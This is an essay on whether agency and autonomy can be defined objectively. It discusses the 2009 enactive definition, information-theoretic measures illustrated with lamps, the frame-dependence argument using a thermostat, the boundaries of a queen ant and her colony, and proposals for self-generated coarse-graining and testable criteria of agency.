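He also says that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, but he bases this mainly on how engineers currently build computers. He says that overcoming the limitation would take an algorithm that generated its own hardware according to its own goals, a new computing architecture, and much more flexible materials than we have now. He thinks this may never happen and is very unlikely to happen soon, but that is a forecast about engineering, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

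Suppose engineers built a machine that made and replaced its own processors, sensors and motors, and used ordinary digital programs to find the materials. Its programs would then help to maintain the hardware they run on. Nothing in the 2009 definition disqualifies the machine for using digital programs. The arguments do support the claim that running a program is never enough by itself for autonomy, because the same program could also run on a rented server whose owner pays for all the repairs.

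Jaeger does not rule out autonomy for every artefact. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish an organism's internal purposes from the purposes people give to a hammer or a thermostat, but they deny that this difference alone separates every organism from every possible machine. Excluding all artefacts would also rule out a bacterium assembled by chemists, even though it would have needs of its own.

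## Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

If engineers built a machine that replaced its own processors, two investigators might still disagree about whether it was an agent because they drew its boundary in different places. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a nearly automatic procedure that would settle such cases using only the equations that describe the system. They suggested that hyperset theory or category theory, branches of mathematics that can handle circular dependence, might supply measures of closure.

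Only parts of that procedure exist. Barandiaran and Egbert computed the norms of a simulated bacterium from its metabolism, but they knew in advance which equations described the metabolism. Researchers have proposed many measures of autonomy and agreed on none. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared a range of them on simple artificial agents that had evolved to solve a navigation task. Agents with quite different internal wiring solved it, which helped to separate measures of the task's demands from measures of the agent's structure.

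### Measuring autonomy with two lamps

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed a measure based on prediction. If a system is autonomous, its present state should help us to predict its next one. We can express uncertainty in bits: the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a result we already know carries none. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits of uncertainty about one that disappear when we learn the other. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, give two versions of the measure:

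```
A* = I(S′; S)       =  H(S′) − H(S′ | S)
A  = I(S′; S | E)   =  H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)
```

*S* is the system's present state, *S′* its next state and *E* the present state of its environment. *H* is uncertainty, *I* is mutual information, and the bar means "once we know". *A\** therefore measures how well the system's state predicts its next state, and *A* measures how much it adds to what the environment already tells us. (The 2008 version of *A* uses the environment's whole history.)

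Suppose the system is a lamp and its environment is a neon sign across the street. Each is on or off, with equal probability at the start.

| How the lamp changes | How the sign changes | *A\** | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at every step | By coin toss | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the sign's last state | By coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the sign's last state | Switches at every step | 1 | 0 |
| Switches at every step | Copies the lamp's last state | 1 | 0 |
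| Switches only if the sign was on | By coin toss | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows give sensible results. A lamp that keeps its own rhythm scores one bit on both measures, and a lamp that follows a random sign scores zero. The next two rows are a problem because an observer would record the same data for both. In each, the lamp and the sign alternate and are always in opposite states, but the sign drives the lamp in one row and the lamp drives the sign in the other.

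Bertschinger and colleagues recommend *A* when the system can't influence its environment, and *A\** when it has full control. This gives the right answer in both rows, but choosing the measure requires already knowing whether the system drives the environment or the environment drives the system. They also define a causal version of the measure for use when the interaction structure is known. The causal version does not resolve cases like the bottom row, where the lamp and the sign jointly determine the next state and neither predicts anything alone.

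Krakauer and colleagues call a system informationally closed if, once we know its current state, knowing the environment's state doesn't help us predict its next state. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) loosely explains this as being able to describe a system without referring to its environment. The lamp that copies an alternating sign is informationally closed, although the sign controls it completely. Informational closure is therefore a much weaker property than operational closure, which concerns which processes would stop if others stopped.

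Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that these calculations also start from a boundary that somebody has drawn. Anil Seth's alternative, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), starts from such a boundary too. It compares how well a variable's own past predicts its future with how well outside variables predict it.

Krakauer and colleagues search for a system's boundary by starting with a few variables and adding others, looking for additions that raise the system's autonomy and lower its dependence on outside information. But neither of their autonomy measures can fall as the system grows. For example, two unrelated lamps in different cities, each switching at every step, score one bit each on *A\** and two bits together. The check on outside information gives no reason to merge them, since neither lamp depended on any. The search can therefore reject some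 bad boundaries, but it can't show whether a system's parts would decay without one another, because the approach, in their words, "forfeits mechanism".

A high score also does not show whose norms a system follows. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (2022) computed these measures for learning programs and found that they matched intuitive ideas of autonomy, but engineers had chosen the programs' rewards. *Hybrid Life* (2022), a survey, describes a proposal by Kolchinsky and Wolpert that goes further by scrambling the information a system shares with its environment, to separate what is causally necessary from what is merely correlated.

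### A thermostat in four frames

The missing boundary might be more than a gap in the mathematics. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments that an observer makes beforehand. All but one of the sixteen authors work at Google DeepMind, and they write from the standpoint of reinforcement learning. They split the 2009 definition into four properties by separating adaptivity from normativity, and argue that each property depends on an arbitrary choice. They use a thermostat to illustrate boundaries and goals, and we can extend the example to the other two properties.

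An observer who draws the thermostat's boundary around the sensor and switch will see firing the boiler as something the thermostat does to its environment, while one who draws it around the whole heating system will see it as an internal event. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang showing that, for learning programs, even the best policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

Whether the thermostat is the source of its action depends on which variables go into the causal model. If the model contains only the room temperature, the switch and the boiler, the heating traces back to the thermostat. If we add the householder who set the dial, the thermostat looks more like a link between her decision and the boiler. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues (2023), who developed a method for discovering agents in causal models and stated that its results depend on the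 choice of variables.

Goals are even harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if that were its goal, and a rock rolling downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. Behaviour alone can't rule such goals out. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action then scores the same. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as preferring the simplest goal, or Dennett's test of whether ascribing a goal is useful.

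A thermostat set to turn the boiler on at 19° and off at 21° changes its output with its input, so it is adaptive by one standard. But an observer who counts only changes in the rule itself will call it fixed, because it does the same thing every time the room reaches 19°. The same thermostat can therefore count as an agent or not, depending on which standard we choose.

Abel and colleagues say that they have no formal proof yet and no principle for choosing between frames. They mostly claim that two frames can disagree about a system, which doesn't make every frame equally good. Someone walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, but neither speed is a matter of choice, and both frames agree on whether she reaches the buffet car. Likewise, perhaps a bacterium is an agent in every frame that a biologist would take seriously, and a rock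 in none.

### Agency as an interpretation

McGregor had already proposed treating agency as an interpretation in 2016. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), by Yoshiyuki Ohmura, Earnest Kota Carr and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, he criticised the 2009 definition as phenomenological and hard to formalise. He suggested describing systems from outside, through the intentional stance, without modelling how they initiate an act. Several later researchers, including Kenton and colleagues, have also modelled agents from outside.

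An advantage of this approach is that it can be made exact. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes work that specifies mathematically how a system's dynamics correspond to an observer's description of the system as making inferences. The correspondence holds even for Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors drive their wheels with nothing like a model in between. But this work starts with a system that already regulates itself successfully, and it does not explain how such a system arises.

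Ohmura and colleagues object that predicting behaviour is a different task from finding the mechanism that causes it, and that the result may vary with how much agency the observer assumes at the start. McGregor is at least partly right about formalisation, because the equations for asymmetry still depend on what a modeller treats as a parameter. He is less obviously right about norms, since Barandiaran and Egbert computed some. An exact theory of when it is reasonable to describe a bacterium as seeking sugar does not settle whether sugar matters to the bacterium independently of that description.

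### A queen ant and her colony

An enactivist can reply that Abel and colleagues have changed the definition. The 2009 paper identifies an individual by whether its processes sustain one another, and offers this as an objective test. An observer can always draw a boundary round a thermostat, but that doesn't show that the thermostat's processes sustain one another. The test also settles the system's norms and what counts as adaptive, since both depend on what keeps the system going, and nothing in the broken thermostat depends on the room being at 20°.

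On these terms an ordinary thermostat fails in every frame considered so far, but a hard frost makes the case less clear. The boiler keeps the pipes from freezing, and if they froze and burst, the boiler would soon cut out. During the frost, then, firing and circulation sustain each other, and the thermostat's switching helps to maintain both. Barandiaran and colleagues could still exclude the heating system because one part regulates the rest by a fixed norm, but they would have to rely on a footnote, since closure alone would not exclude it.

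Closure can also pick out more than one boundary. A queen ant and her colony each form a loop:

> the queen: digestion → energy for repairing tissue → a working gut → digestion
>
> the colony: the queen lays eggs → the eggs become workers → the workers bring food → the queen lays eggs

The queen's body passes the 2009 test of closure, and so does the colony. If the test is read literally, two queens in different countries also pass when treated as one system, because every process depends on others within the pair. The word "interdependent" presumably excludes that case. We could exclude it precisely by requiring a chain of dependence from every process to every other, which graph theorists call strong connectivity. If we also require the set to be as large as possible, no process can belong to two such sets, so the boundary is unique.

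Requiring the largest set gives a unique boundary, but it is the colony's. The queen needs the workers' food and the colony needs her eggs, so her digestion belongs to the larger network and she no longer counts as an individual. If we drop the requirement, both the queen and the colony have valid boundaries. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, since they allow autonomous systems to share materials and expect most natural agents to involve several levels. Krakauer and colleagues also allow individuals within individuals.

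Two boundaries need not produce a contradiction. When the queen eats, she may be acting as an agent, while for the colony the meal is an internal transfer. The 2009 definition already applies to a particular system in a particular interaction, so an investigator can consider the queen and the colony separately without deciding which of them really exists.

The observer still has to choose how to list the processes. If the list treats "foraging by workers" as one process, the colony depends on it, but if each worker has a separate entry, the colony depends on none of them, because it can lose any one. The observer also chooses how long to watch. A colony that loses its queen may survive for months, so someone who watches for a week will not see that it needs her. The enactive reply therefore answers the claim that any boundary will do, since no plausible list would make a pen and a lamp depend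 on each other for their existence, but it does not provide a boundary that is independent of the observer's choices.

### Putting the frame inside the system

Perhaps the system itself can determine which details matter. In physics, coarse-graining means replacing many small details with a few large-scale quantities, as when we give a gas's temperature instead of the speeds of its molecules. The observer ordinarily picks those quantities, but Horibe and Suzuki propose that a living system also generates its own. For example, the molecules in a cell's signalling network could combine in an enormous number of ways, but their interactions depend only on certain differences among those combinations.

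Horibe and Suzuki add that these large-scale quantities must in turn constrain the parts. They call this downward causation and stress that it involves no new physical forces. Their example is *E. coli*, which uses a rise in temperature as a signal of a coming fall in oxygen and shuts down genes for respiration in advance.

For Horibe and Suzuki, an agent needs both halves of this loop, and the loop must arise from the system's own activity. A Watt governor has the downward half, because the angle of its spinning arms controls the steam valve, but they say it does no coarse-graining. A large language model has both halves, but developers shape them to fit an external objective, so Horibe and Suzuki class it as "structural self-organization", not an agent. A bacterium qualifies as a minimal agent if it reorganises itself to protect its metabolism when conditions change.

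The observer is harder to remove from the definition of agency than Horibe and Suzuki's account suggests. The angle of the governor's arms reflects the speed of a whole engine, and an observer could fairly call that a summary of countless small events. Horibe and Suzuki treat it as direct physical coupling instead, which looks like another choice of frame. They also rely on a gap between a system's own dynamics and any fixed model an observer makes of it, but a good enough observer could include the system's reorganisation in the model. They allow for this and say that the gap is one of organisation, not prediction. In that case, whether the system is an agent depends on where its dynamics originate.

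Their evidence about origins is also ambiguous. When experimenters reversed the link between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken their response. That adjustment came from selection on a lineage, not from any single cell. If training doesn't count as the model's own activity, it is hard to see why selection should count as the bacterium's. A defender would do better to point to what the cell needs now. Horibe and Suzuki also concede that the available measures for detecting such loops are still evaluations made from outside.

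Ohmura and colleagues ask how a system could start an act, without considering the boundary. They divide agency into four levels: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and agent determinism, in which the agent itself determines what it does. Their model is meant for the last level, with human beings as the main example.

Ohmura and colleagues address the problem of supervenience. One property supervenes on others if it can't change unless they do, as an average can't change unless at least one of the numbers does. A change in the average therefore can't come first and cause the numbers to change. They avoid this problem by using several such properties together with a sequence that selects how to combine them. For example, a controller for two rooms might sometimes regulate their average temperature and sometimes the difference between them. Both quantities supervene on the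 two temperatures, but the selection of which one to regulate doesn't, and it can follow its own laws. When the selection changes, feedback then changes the temperatures, so the higher-level change comes first.

This gives a clear sense in which a system can initiate something. But any physical controller has to store its current selection somewhere. If we count that memory among the lower-level parts, the selection can't change unless one of those parts does, so it is no longer independent of them. Whether the higher level has its own laws then seems to depend on what the modeller included in the lower level, which is very close to the choice of variables that Abel and colleagues describe.

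### An empty label or a research programme

Observers have so much choice in how they identify an agent that the concept may not be scientifically useful. If an experiment counts against the claim that something is an agent, defenders of the claim could always redraw the boundary or pick another timescale. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) for the similar criticism that biologists often use "agency" as an intuitive label for behaviour they don't yet understand, and that no experiment could refute claims of agency.

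López-Díaz and Gershenson's answer, published in June 2026, is to say what evidence would count. They require anyone who calls a system an agent to specify its organisation, the interventions that would test it, and the conditions it needs to remain viable. They also separate four conditions that people often run together:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the constraints that make it what it is.
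- *Goal-directedness*: its activity is biased towards staying viable.
- *Agency*: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness*: it can rebuild the variables and norms by which its future viability is defined.

They derive these features from diagrams of how a self-producing system's parts make one another, by deleting relations and examining what remains. The features are only partially ordered, so a system can have some of them without acquiring them in a single fixed sequence.

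One criticism of the 2009 account is that it is too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can also keep returning to a stable state. This is unfair, because the definition requires the norm to come from the system's own viability, and Barandiaran had already explained why a tornado doesn't qualify. The criticism applies better to the clause that counts any helpful change as adaptive. Requiring anticipation is stricter. Under that requirement, Egbert's simulated bacterium would probably be goal-directed but not an agent, because it has no sensors and responds only to how much catalyst it has now.

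The programme does make some claims testable. If *E. coli* anticipates a loss of oxygen, its genes should respond to warmth before the oxygen falls, which an experiment can check. A sceptic could accept every such result and still ask why biologists should group anticipation and self-repair under the word "agency" rather than study each separately. To answer, López-Díaz and Gershenson would have to show that the features occur together for a reason, so that finding some of them lets us predict others. They describe their list of experimental signatures as provisional and their four conditions as defeasible, meaning open to exceptions. That is sensible for now, but the more exceptions they allow, the harder it will be for any experiment to count against the conditions.
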